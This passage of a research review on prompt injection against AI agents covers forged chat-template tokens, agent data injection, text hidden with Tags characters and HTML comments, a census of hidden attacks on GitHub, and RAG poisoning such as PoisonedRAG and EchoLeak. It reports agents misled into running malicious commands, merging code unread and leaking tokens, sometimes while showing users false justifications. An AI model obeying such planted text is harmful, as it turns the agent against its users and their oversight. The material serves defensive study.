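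The reserved, split and matched prompts contain exactly the same characters. The matched prompt is needed because an unusual division of words into tokens can change a model's behaviour on its own. The value of the reserved tokens to the attacker is therefore

Δ = ASR(matched) − ASR(split)

The table gives the average success rates, with Δ in percentage points.

| Model and attack | Reserved | Matched | Split | Plain text | Δ |
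|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, harmful action | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, data theft | 90.9% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 41.6% | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful action | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, data theft | 99.5% | 99.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5, harmful action | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5, data theft | 92.3% | 92.7% | 27.2% | 8.0% | 65.5 |
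| Seed-OSS-36B, harmful action | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, data theft | 76.9% | 78.6% | 39.3% | 57.8% | 39.3 |

The extra tokens made almost no difference, since the matched rate was always within 1.7 points of the reserved rate. On three of the four families, the reserved tokens added 39 to 66 points. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, the split markers did worse than plain words, so the look of the template alone gave the attacker no advantage there.

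#### Why Qwen3-8B differs

On Qwen3-8B, the attack's success depended mostly on the exact characters in the markers. The split markers succeeded in 75.3% of the harmful-action cases, far more than plain text, and capitalising one letter in each marker lowered the success rate by 39 percentage points. The same change lowered it by less than 10 points on every other model tested.

Qwen3-8B normally writes a block of reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed this block, Δ for harmful actions rose from 8 to 50 points. The attack with reserved tokens became slightly more successful, while the success rate of the attack with split markers fell to 35.8%. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the reserved token directly signals a new turn, while without it the model has to infer the new turn from the characters.

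That explanation is plausible, but suppressing the reasoning also raised the share of split-marker runs with no tool call, from 25% to 64% in a repeat of the experiment. The model therefore often stopped following the attacker's instructions without returning to the user's task.

These results also help explain why Deng and colleagues found no effect. Zhan and colleagues recreated that group's measurement on cases that met the same selection criteria. The starting probability was above 0.99 in every Qwen3-8B case, so the measurement could barely show differences between encodings. The test also made the model begin a tool call and measured only which tool it would name, whereas in a full run the model can call no tool. When Zhan and colleagues split the markers into single characters and counted actual calls, attack success fell by 54 points on the same model.

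#### Where the effect comes from

Zhan and colleagues also left every token in place and replaced only the input vectors at the marker positions. On Llama-3.1, using the vector of a different reserved token kept the ASR at 96.1%, compared with 98.2% originally. Using the average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary pieces lowered it to 58.4%. The model evidently responds to something in the vector but doesn't need the vector of that exact marker.

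Post-training seems to give reserved markers their advantage. Zhan and colleagues compared three models with their base versions, which had not yet learned to follow instructions as an assistant. They measured how strongly each model favoured the attacker's tool over the user's. The reserved markers had no advantage in any of the base versions, but they had one in all three finished models. The shift was large for Qwen3-1.7B and much smaller for the other two. Training a model to respect genuine boundaries may therefore also make forged ones more effective.

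The advantage was smaller on AgentDojo's full tasks, at 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B, partly because the attacks succeeded less often in the first place. In the banking environment, for example, splitting the markers reduced the ASR on Llama-3.1 from 22.5% to 6.7%, a drop of only 16 points that still removed most of the successful attacks.

### What this means for role confusion

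Style, the main cue in Ye and colleagues' account of role confusion, can't fully explain the results of the fixed-character experiment. The reserved and split prompts had the same style, wording and claimed source, but on three model families the attack succeeded far more often with reserved tokens.

The two findings are compatible. Ye and colleagues tested genuine tool tags around user-style text, whereas Zhan and colleagues tested whether a forged boundary adds to a command's influence. A genuine tool tag may be too weak to counteract the influence of text that sounds like a user, while a forged marker after it may still help a command that would otherwise fail.

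The choice of models may also matter. Half of the models in Ye and colleagues' main comparison of style and tags came from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, which Zhan and colleagues did not test. Another was a Qwen3 model, from the family in which the characters had the most influence. But gpt-oss-120b also responded very strongly to forged markers in the ChatInject tests. The ChatInject comparison changed the text as well as the tokens, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reserved tokens.

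Forged markers might also work without making the text seem to come from a particular role. When Zhan and colleagues replaced the forged system turn with a forged user turn, Δ changed by less than 3 points on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1. Those models seem to respond more to the start of a new turn than to its role. But on GLM-4.5, Δ fell by 25 points because the split user marker was a much more effective attack than the split system marker.

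### The tokenizer option

The server chooses the tokens, so its operator can keep a forged marker from being encoded as a reserved token without changing any text. Tokenizers from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, have an option that encodes the strings of special tokens as ordinary text. Turning it on for tool results puts the attacker in the split condition. On Llama-3.1, that would reduce the standard attack's success from 98.2% to 39.7% for harmful actions, a large improvement, but the agent would still be easy to hijack.

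The option applies only to tokens that the model's configuration declares special. Many configurations list the markers around tool calls and tool results as ordinary additions to the vocabulary, so the option leaves those markers intact. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face that met their technical criteria. These models used 67 distinct tokenizer configurations, of which 33, covering 255 models, had this gap. The configurations for Llama-3.1 and gpt-oss did not.

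An attacker can exploit the gap by closing the tool result and opening a false one. Zhan and colleagues built a forged block using only the tokens that the option misses, and found that the reserved tokens strengthened the attack by 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models they tested. The block was 18 to 51 points weaker than a forged system turn, so the gap is less serious than the number of affected models might suggest.

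They closed the gap by encoding trusted and untrusted text separately and turning off the matching of all reserved tokens for the untrusted part. The harness must track which text came from outside, because the tokenizer encodes forged and real markers the same way once everything is in one string. The fix had little effect on ordinary use. It changed none of the tokens in 545 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, and agents completed about as many tasks with it as without it. A document that quotes the markers, such as a guide to chat templates, would be encoded differently but keep all its characters.

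Separate encoding does not stop an attacker who adapts to it. On all four models, Zhan and colleagues found alternative payloads that came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the undefended success rate for harmful actions. The defence is still worth having because it adds little overhead and defeats many straightforward copies of a template, but it can't be the only protection. Only whoever runs the tokenizer can apply it, so a company using a closed model has to rely on the model's provider to do so.

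### False data without a command

A forged boundary can mislead an agent even if the planted text contains no instructions. Choi and colleagues (July 2026) call this agent data injection. The attacker makes planted text look like information that a tool or the harness produced, such as a comment's author, and the agent relies on it while doing what the user asked.

They divide the agent's context into instructions I, trusted data D_T and untrusted data D_U. In an email, the sender's address is trusted because the mail service supplies it, whereas the body is untrusted. If the attacker adds text D_A to the untrusted data, and ‖ means that one piece of text is embedded in another, a successful instruction injection makes the model behave as if

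(I, D_T, D_U ‖ D_A) were (I ‖ D_A, D_T, D_U)

while a successful data injection makes it behave as if

(I, D_T, D_U ‖ D_A) were (I, D_T ‖ D_A, D_U)

In the second case, the model could correctly recognise that all the text came from a tool and ignore every instruction in it, but still misjudge which parts the tool itself generated and which it only relayed.

#### A false author, button and tool record

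Choi and colleagues' attack targets a developer who asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in an issue. A stranger posts a comment on the issue containing what looks like a second comment, in which the maintainer recommends a malicious shell command as the fix. The planted text doesn't need to include an instruction to run the command, because the developer has already asked for the maintainer's fix. The attack worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

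Agents that browse the web are open to a similar trick. Many of them receive a simplified list of a page's contents, in which each button has a number. An attacker can write a product review that includes an imitation of a "read more" button, using the number of the real "buy" button. An agent trying to read the rest of the review then makes a purchase. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source agent Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gave page elements random identifiers that the attacker couldn't predict.

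The attacker can also invent part of the agent's own history. Choi and colleagues submitted a malicious code change with a false record in its description, which showed that the agent had already fetched the code and received a harmless version. The agents then approved and merged the real change without reading it. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable to this attack too.

The coding agents asked for the user's permission before running a command or merging code, but this gave little protection because the explanation they displayed came from the same misreading. The user would read that the maintainer had recommended the command or that the code had passed review. To catch the error, the user would have to open the issue or the code separately, which is much of the work they had given the agent. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

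#### How often it works

Choi and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer versions have since replaced all six. When the data was in JSON, a common format for tool results, the planted text misled the models in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts. False buttons on web pages succeeded in 33.3% to 100% of attempts, with the highest rate against GPT-5.2.

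A language model often treats a rough copy of a role marker or tag as a real boundary, whereas in SQL injection the attacker has to produce punctuation that the database's parser accepts. Even so, a complete and consistent false record worked better than a few stray fields, which misled the models in at most 20% of attempts.

Choi and colleagues extended the AgentDojo benchmark with 108 data attacks. GPT-5.2 followed only 0.2% of the benchmark's existing instruction injections, but 49.1% of the data attacks succeeded. The usual test, which covers only instruction injections, would have made this agent look almost immune to prompt injection. Memorisation may explain part of the difference, since the old payloads had been public for some time.

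Splitting reserved tokens wouldn't prevent most of these attacks, because the false comments and buttons use ordinary characters. A detector trained to find injected instructions flagged none of the 108 payloads. Adding random labels to the names of data fields, similar to Atlas's identifiers, cut the ASR to 28.7% and reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed only slightly, from 86.5% to 83.3%. Only a strict form of data-flow tracking, which records where each piece of data came from and restricts how the agent may use it, stopped every attack, but the agent then completed just 36.5% of its ordinary tasks.

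## Text that people cannot see but agents read

A user who opens an issue to check whether an agent misread it will miss any text that the agent received but the browser does not display. An attacker can hide text this way with ordinary formatting features, most of which also have legitimate uses.

### One document, two versions

People write GitHub issues in Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings and links with symbols and also accepts some HTML. GitHub's website turns this source into a formatted page. Most agents receive the source instead, so they also get any text that the page doesn't show.

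The table compares the main ways to hide text.

| Technique | Where people don't see the text | Where they might see it | What removes it before the model reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment, a note that browsers ignore | Any rendered page, including GitHub | The page's source | A comment filter; most conversions to plain text |
| Styling that hides an element or shrinks it to nothing | Websites, package registries, documentation sites, editor previews | GitHub, which strips such styling | Extraction from the rendered page, for some kinds of styling |
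| Text in the background colour | Websites; GitHub, through its notation for mathematics | Any page, if the reader selects the text or changes the colour theme | A contrast check; giving the agent a screenshot instead of text |
| Unicode Tags characters | Almost everywhere | Programs that mark unknown characters | A filter for that range of characters |

Converting HTML to plain text normally removes instructions hidden in comments, because it discards comments along with the tags. But it also discards the styling, which makes white-on-white text and text too small to read harder to detect, because they come out looking like any other text.

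#### How Tags characters work

In 2001 Unicode, the standard for encoding text, added a block of invisible characters called Tags. They mirror the printable characters of ASCII, the older set of basic English letters, digits and punctuation. They were meant to label the language of a text. Unicode no longer recommends that use, but some regional flag emoji need them.

If an ASCII character has code point c, its Tags counterpart has the code point, in hexadecimal,

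t = c + E0000

The Unicode tag character for capital R (0052), for example, is E0052. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* lists a hidden phrase this way, character by character. Under a Unicode rule quoted in Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, software that doesn't support these characters should show nothing for them and leave the neighbouring text unchanged. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) says that virtually no font draws them. It proposes a benign use, in which a teacher hides text in an assignment to reveal which students pasted the assignment into a chatbot.

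In January 2024, Riley Goodside showed that invisible instructions in pasted text could make ChatGPT create an image. Cisco's *Understanding and mitigating Unicode tag prompt injection* attributes this to the tokenizer, which splits each hidden character into a tag and the original character, so the model can reassemble the message.

Unicode contains other invisible characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet. Of these, 130 had no visible effect in any of the three, though some might show up in other programs.

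### Being hidden does not make text persuasive

Hiding a payload keeps human reviewers from seeing it but gives the model no additional reason to obey it, because a hidden comment in an issue arrives in the same tool result, with the same role, as the visible report. To give the payload authority, the attacker still needs something else, such as a forged role marker or a convincing claim to be the maintainer.

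Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, tested whether models would follow invisible instructions. Each of 30 trivia questions came with a hidden instruction to give a particular wrong answer. Graves wrote the instruction either in Tags characters or in a binary code made of two zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. In some runs, the system prompt mentioned the hidden characters or explained how to decode them. Some runs also gave the model a tool for running Python code.

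Without a hint or the tool, each of the five models complied at most 1.1% of the time. With the tool alone, compliance ranged from 0% to 11%. With both, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction written in Tags characters, and GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of those written in the binary code.

An attacker who controls only a web page can't put a hint in the system prompt, so the high figures mainly show that models can decode the text when someone tells them to. The hints may also have given the hidden text some authority, because they were in the system prompt and described the text as an instruction.

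GPT-5.2 almost never followed instructions in Tags characters, even with help. Graves suspects the cause is a difference between the providers' tokenizers. The characters may also never have reached the model. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* reported in 2025 that a few vendors had added fixes at the interface through which programs send text to a model.

Hidden text was sometimes less effective when it used familiar attack wording. Claude Opus 4 followed 32.0% of plain instructions but only 23.9% of those phrased as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Those orders always came with full decoding rules, which the plain instructions often lacked, so the wording probably reduced compliance by more than this difference. Claude Sonnet 4's compliance rose from 43.7% to 59.6% with the attack wording, but the extra decoding help could explain the increase.

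Hiding text also matters less when nobody reads it before the agent does. Many projects run a triage agent that labels and sorts each new issue as soon as someone opens it. A visible payload would reach that agent just as quickly as a hidden one. Hiding the payload mostly makes a maintainer less likely to notice and remove it afterwards.

### A census of hidden text on GitHub

Demonstrations can't show how often people plant such text. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, November 2026) is the first large count for GitHub. It covers every public issue and pull request (a proposed code change) opened from June to September 2026, about 95 million. It also covers another 48 million or so items, including comments, from GH Archive, a partial public record of GitHub activity. Those items go back to August 2025.

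#### Searching for concealment

Nakibly and Babo searched for text that GitHub doesn't display, regardless of its content or language. In issues, pull requests and comments, this meant HTML comments. They chose this method because searching for phrases that attackers use produced mostly false alarms. In a one-month trial with 3,721 such phrases, 116 of the 123 candidates were false alarms. Many were ordinary English that happened to match a phrase, and others came from people reporting or discussing prompt injection.

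| Step | Items remaining |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments scanned | 142,716,078 |
| Contained hidden text, leaving out routine software markers | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a fast model, gpt-5.6-luna | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger model, gpt-5.6-terra | 13,141 |
| Remained after the template check | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by manual review | 2,281 |

The template check was needed because GitHub copies a project's template into each new issue or pull request, so whoever opens one appears to have written any hidden note in the template. Such notes made up 60% of what the second model had kept.

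Reviewers then examined every remaining item and its repository. The second model had labelled 1,019 of these items as attacks, but the reviewers confirmed only 32. They found 11 more that it had put in another category, for a total of 43. A count based on the models alone would have been more than 20 times too high. The totals are lower bounds because reviewers could not recover anything that the first model had missed.

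#### Four uses

Whether an instruction counts as an attack depends on whose agent it targets. A project that tells its own agent to skip an issue is configuring the agent, but an outsider who hides the same instruction may be attacking it. Nakibly and Babo sorted the findings into four uses.

| Use | Findings | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party orchestration | 1,519 | To coordinate a project's own agents | An agent claims an issue so that other agents leave it alone |
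| Content override | 374 | To steer what an agent writes | A contributor asks the AI reviewer to write in Japanese |
| Defensive text | 345 | To restrict, identify or trap agents | A template tells agents not to fill in the section for humans |
| Attack | 43 | To turn someone else's agent against that person's interests | A false notice tells a triage agent to approve an issue |

The 43 attacks made up about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen were attempts to steal secrets such as access tokens, 16 to use the agent for a side job, and eight to forge its verdict. One account posted 11 of the attacks on a single day, in its own repositories, as bait for visiting agents. Any agent that took on the work was supposed to promote the account's other projects first. Six more attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use for tests, but the reviewers still counted them because the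 services could have received real secrets.

Many of the other attackers chose their targets carefully. Twenty-four attacks addressed a specific kind of agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only from the project's configuration. Nineteen targeted repositories owned by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

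The most elaborate example appeared in July 2026, in an issue in the repository for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The visible text was an ordinary bug report about API keys. A hidden comment addressed the project's duplicate-finding agent by its role and claimed that the agent was in a special maintenance mode. It then told the agent to use its real shell tool, by name, to copy an access token to a place where later steps might expose it. The comment also included a step to get past GitHub's masking of secrets. The census counts such attempts but does not establish whether any live agent obeyed one.

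On 10 November, 34 of the 43 hidden attacks were still online with their text intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed. An agent that reads a closed issue for background still receives the payload. Maintainers seem to treat deleting these attacks as a low priority, or else they never find them.

#### A channel that anyone can write to

The large number of orchestration markers surprised Nakibly and Babo, who had no category for them at first. In one project, several agents share a queue of issues. An agent that wants an issue posts a hidden comment with its name and the time, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. The agent with the earliest claim gets the issue. Other projects use hidden markers to pass on work, record the state of a review or give their AI reviewer an instruction.

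A marker of this kind is ordinary text in a public thread, so anyone who can comment can write one. An outsider might use markers to claim issues and keep the project's agents away from them, or to mark a change as having passed review. The census found 47 markers across 10 projects that recorded an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check.

Safer tokenization would not prevent such a forgery, just as it would not prevent the false comments that Choi and colleagues planted. The program or agent that reads the marker has to guard against forgery, and it can do so by checking whether the account that posted the marker belongs to the project. Nakibly and Babo did not audit whether projects make this check, so it is unknown how many markers would work for an outsider. They also did not find an attack that copied a project's real marker. The false triage notices they found used formats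 that the attackers had invented.

The opportunity is growing. Between June and September 2026, orchestration rose from 1.9 to 10.1 findings per million new issues and pull requests, but attacks showed no clear trend, with 15 in June and four in September. Five projects produced 56% of the orchestration, so a change in one project's software can move the total considerably.

#### Few Tags characters in practice

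The researchers also searched the README files of the two million most-starred repositories for all four techniques in the first table. A README is the introduction on a project's front page. They found text aimed at agents in 107 repositories, four of which contained attacks. In 105 of the 107, the text was in an HTML comment.

Invisible Unicode characters appeared in 1,777 READMEs, almost always for ordinary reasons such as emoji or Persian spelling. The researchers decoded them all and found only one instruction for agents, to praise a particular contributor.

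This suggests that Tags characters are much rarer in practice than in security demonstrations. The search did not cover issues and comments, so it is weaker evidence about those. Unlike READMEs, which maintainers write, issues come from strangers, and a stranger who knows that a project removes comments has more reason to try another technique.

### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo gave the 43 attacks to five models in an offline test. Each model acted as the kind of agent the attack targeted, with a short system prompt and four simulated tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. The researchers recorded the tool calls in the model's first response but did not run them.

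| Model | Obeyed all or part of the attack | Returned no answer | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 8 of 43 (19%) | 0 | 3 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| claude-haiku-5-5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| claude-sonnet-5-5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| claude-opus-5-5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

The model that obeyed was the smallest and fastest of the five, the kind a project would probably run on every new issue. Seven of its eight failures involved triage agents. It followed half of the instructions to forge a verdict, compared with four of the 19 to steal secrets.

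This model also screened items for the census, so it had already flagged all 43 payloads as likely injections. During screening, it saw the hidden text separately, with instructions to flag anything doubtful. As an agent, it had a different task and encountered the text inside an issue. The result resembles the gap that Dong and colleagues found between detecting an attack and resisting it, and suggests that a model that works well as a detector may not be safe as an agent.

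Claude Opus returned no answer for 22 of the issues with the hidden text, compared with six without it. If a deployed triage agent behaved the same way, an outsider could use a hidden comment to stop it from labelling an issue.

When the researchers removed HTML comments, no model complied with any attack. This was partly because of their method. They had searched only for payloads in HTML comments, so every payload was in one, and they counted an action as compliance only if the model did not also take it on the version without comments. The result confirms that the hidden text caused the eight failures, but it can't show how well removing comments would work against attackers who knew about it.

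#### What the replay leaves open

The 19% figure does not estimate how often attacks on GitHub succeed. Each model had one response per attack, so the test could miss a model that acted safely at first but followed the planted instructions after reading the result of its first tool call. The system prompts were approximations, and a real project's harness might filter the issue or withhold the shell tool. On the other hand, a project might run a model older than those tested, which could be more vulnerable.

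The four perfect scores also come from a small sample. A model with an independent 5% chance of obeying each attack would have about an 11% chance of obeying none of 43. Eleven of the attacks were near-copies from the same account, so the effective sample is even smaller.

### Hidden instructions on the open web

GitHub had 16 findings of hidden text aimed at agents per million items. Nakibly and Babo compare this with roughly 13 per million web pages, a figure they derived from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). That study searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections across 1.2 billion web addresses in an October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive, and then checked the matches.

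The figure of 13 per million is a little too high. It is all 15,387 confirmed injections divided by the number of addresses in Common Crawl, but 3,312 of those injections came from two other search services. Common Crawl alone gives about 10 per million. The similarity between the web and GitHub rates is probably a coincidence, because they measure different things. The web study included visible text and missed any injection without a known phrase, while most of the GitHub findings were projects' notes to their own agents.

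On the web, many site owners were trying to interfere with the programs that collect their pages. The largest group, 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt an AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots. Only 13 were meant to extract data, whereas theft was the most common aim of the attacks on GitHub. A web page's author seldom knows which agent will visit or what it can do, but an attacker on GitHub can often read the target's configuration first.

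Google reported a similar mixture in April 2026 after its own search of Common Crawl. It found pranks, advice for AI summaries, attempts to promote businesses and efforts to keep agents away. The malicious examples were mostly crude, but their number rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no overall rate, so the absolute size of that increase is hard to know.

#### Where web authors hide text

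HTML comments are the main hiding place on GitHub, but they held only 356 of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. More than half of all the injections they found were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends before the page. Browsers don't display headers, and an agent receives them only if its harness passes on the server's whole response.

In the visible structure of pages, the most common technique was low contrast between text and background, with 2,397 cases. The study counted any contrast ratio below 4.5, the usual minimum in accessibility guidelines, as low, so some of this text would have been faint but readable. It also counted text outside the visible part of the window as invisible, though readers might have been able to scroll to some of it. Its estimate that 87% of the injections were invisible is therefore probably somewhat high, although about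 70% were in places that no browser displays.

#### The form in which a model receives the page

Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise a sample of 100 injected pages, giving them each page in four forms. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with HTML, 1.1% with a snapshot of the rendered page and 0.2% with the server's full response. Small models did worst, following the instruction in 8.0% of plain-text runs.

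One explanation is that the HTML contained evidence that the text was hidden, which made the models more suspicious of it. If so, hiding a payload from people can make it less persuasive to a model, unless the harness discards that evidence. But many of the HTML runs failed because the pages were too long for some models. The error rate was 20.3% for HTML, compared with 0.7% for plain text. The snapshots had few errors, but some may have left out the hidden text. The plain-text figure may understate how often models obey hidden text, because the conversion would have removed any text in headers or comments.

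### Whether to strip hidden text

The simplest defence is to remove hidden text before the agent receives it. GitHub strips hidden characters and HTML comments from issues and pull requests before passing them to its coding agent, Copilot cloud agent. This filtering has an advantage over the general injection detectors discussed later because it takes little compute and doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

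Removing every HTML comment would have disabled all 43 attacks in the census, but it would also have removed the other 2,238 findings, about 52 for every attack. Agents would no longer receive each other's claims, and contributors' agents would miss the notice to leave a section for a human. A project could move some of these messages into visible text, labels or configuration files, but it would first have to know which hidden messages it relied on. Approvals belong in a label that only maintainers can set, whether or not comments are removed.

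Broad Unicode filters also damage ordinary text, because several South Asian scripts and many emoji need zero-width characters. Graves recommends removing Tags characters and suspicious runs of zero-width characters instead of every invisible character. Even a filter limited to Tags would break some regional flag emoji unless it made an exception for them, but that seems acceptable for an agent that reads bug reports.

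Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering hidden text by author, so that the agent receives it only from the project's members and bots. This would preserve most orchestration while blocking markers forged by outsiders. GitHub already applies a stricter version to Copilot cloud agent, which never receives comments from people without write access to the repository.

The census reveals two difficulties with filtering hidden text by author. First, defensive text often comes from a project's template but appears in an outsider's pull request, so the filter would need to compare it with the template before deleting it. Second, the attacker owned the repositories containing the 11 bait issues, so a filter that trusted repository owners would have let all 11 through to a visitor's agent. The visitor's harness should keep hidden text only if an account the visitor trusts wrote it, which may mean keeping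 none in an unfamiliar repository.

Filters for hidden text do not stop instructions written in plain sight. The census excluded visible injections, so it doesn't show how many attackers already use them. If more agents receive only the text that people can see, attackers will have to put their instructions where a maintainer could find them. That makes an attack easier to discover, but a triage agent may have acted on it before anyone looks.

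## Instructions in retrieved documents, in agents and in retrieval-augmented systems

An attacker can plant a payload, without hiding it, in any text that an AI system might look up, such as a help article, an email or a wiki page. The payload has no effect until the system retrieves it into the model's context. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds text for the model, whereas an agent chooses what to open. That difference affects how often a payload reaches the model and how much harm it can do.

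### How retrieval-augmented generation works

A company might have a chatbot that answers employees' questions about internal policies. Before anyone uses it, software splits each policy document into passages, often a few hundred words long. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the software stores the vectors in an index. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors, even if they share few words.

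When an employee asks how much leave new fathers get, the embedding model converts the question into a vector too. The software compares it with the stored vectors, often by cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is a passage's. The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows. The software inserts the k highest-scoring passages, perhaps five, into the context along with the question. The model then writes an answer based on them.

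None of these steps checks whether a passage is true or who wrote it. A high score means only that the passage is on the same topic as the question. Splitting a document can also remove a warning. If the document begins with a note that it is an unofficial draft, a passage from its third page reaches the model without the note.

### False facts and planted instructions

Suppose someone adds a passage to the company's document store saying that new fathers get two days' leave, when they actually get 20. The chatbot gives the wrong answer, even though the model correctly treats the passage as information. Another attacker might add a passage telling the chatbot to send everyone who asks about leave to a payroll site that the attacker runs. If the model obeys, it is at fault, because under the instruction hierarchy retrieved text has no authority to give commands.

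A model that recognised the source of every passage could ignore the planted instruction but would still repeat the false figure. To prevent that, the company would have to control who can add documents or check the passage against other sources. The false figure affects only questions about leave, while an instruction can direct the system to do anything it is able to do.

Research on false facts gives the clearest account of how an attacker gets text into the context. The false figure is not, strictly speaking, context poisoning, because it introduces neither an instruction nor a false structure.

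### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou et al., 2024) describes an attack in which the attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds texts to the document store to make the system give that answer. Each text must score high enough for the software to retrieve it, so persuasive writing alone may not be enough. The text must also lead the model to the chosen answer, which a bare copy of the question would not do, even though it would rank high, because it contains no answer.

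Zou and colleagues built each text from two parts, one for each condition. In the version of the attack that needs no access to the retriever's internals, the first part is the question itself, and a language model writes the second part to support the false answer.

They tested this version on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with a store of 2,681,468 clean texts. After they planted five texts for each target question, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of those questions. None of the five baselines they compared it with reached 70%. Neither paraphrasing nor perplexity checks, which look for text to which a language model assigns low probability, gave enough protection.

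Five texts make up only about one in 536,000 of the texts in that store, but the size of the store matters little because the planted texts only have to outrank the few genuine passages on the same subject. In a system that retrieves five passages, all five could be planted, leaving the model with no genuine passages to compare them with.

The models in these tests are long out of date, so the 97% is weak evidence of how current models would judge a doubtful passage. The retrieval half of the result is probably more applicable today, since many systems still rank passages by similarity.

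The attacker also has to anticipate the question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes two attacks. In the simpler one, the planted text repeats the target question, calls the correct answer outdated and gives a false one. This works on the target question, but the system still answers correctly when someone asks a related question that is not a paraphrase. The second attack is meant to fix this by having a language model, such as GPT-4o-mini, write the falsehood as a coherent piece of information.

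An earlier method, summarised in *RevPRAG* (2024), altered individual tokens to make planted texts more similar to a whole set of questions. *RevPRAG* itself proposes a defence that examines the model's activations for signs of a poisoned answer, much as Dong and colleagues used probes to look for injections in tool results.

### EchoLeak, an attack on a deployed product

Microsoft 365 Copilot draws on an organisation's emails and documents to answer employees' questions, so anyone who can email an employee can add text to what it searches. In 2025, the security company Aim Security used this to extract private data in an attack called EchoLeak.

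*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker sent an email containing instructions and Copilot retrieved it. The model followed the instructions, retrieved other data from the victim's organisation and encoded it in a web request that the attacker could observe. The attacker needed no account there, and the victim did not have to click on anything.

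Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, describes it in its title as the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. "Real-world" refers to the product, since Microsoft, which fixed the flaw on its own servers, reported no known attacks on customers.

An earlier flaw in the same product leaked data only if the user clicked a link. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a phishing email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into the link, in characters the user could not see. The flaw came to light in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Amazon dealt with a data leak in its assistant Amazon Q for Business by no longer displaying links.

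*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to Gmail. An email contained visually hidden instructions for the research agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring only its own computers and browsers might not have detected it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. As with EchoLeak, there is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

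### Three probabilities

For a planted instruction to succeed, the system has to retrieve it, the model has to obey it, and the action has to work. The chance of all three is

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(obeyed given retrieved) × P(action completed given obeyed)

PoisonedRAG's two conditions correspond to the first two terms, with "obeyed" replaced by "believed". The false answer is itself the harm, so the attack needs no third step. In the 2024 Copilot flaw, the third term depended on the user clicking the link, whereas EchoLeak needed no click. A vendor that stops displaying links lowers the third term but doesn't make the model less likely to obey planted instructions.

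The following figures are invented. Suppose the system retrieves a payload for 20% of queries, the model obeys it 10% of the time, and the action always works. The chance of success is then

0.2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.02

or 2% per query. If 100 queries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^100 ≈ 0.87

Suppose the same payload is instead in start-up text, such as a project file. The harness loads this text every session, so the first term is 1 and the chance of success is 10% per session. If sessions are again independent, the attacker has an 87% chance of at least one success after about 19 sessions.

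As with repeated posts on an issue tracker, real attempts are not independent, and this can greatly change the result. The 10% chance of obedience could mean that the model obeys at random one time in ten. It could also mean that there is a 10% chance that the model is vulnerable to this particular payload, in which case it always obeys, and otherwise it never does. The chance of success on any one query is 2% either way, but in the second case the chance of at least one success in 100 queries is only about 10%.

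The outcomes of retrieval attempts are also correlated. The same question usually retrieves the same passages, so if employees keep asking the same ten questions, a payload that matches none of them may never reach the model. A new version of the model can change the attack's odds of success for every user at once. Someone may notice the first successful attack and delete the document.

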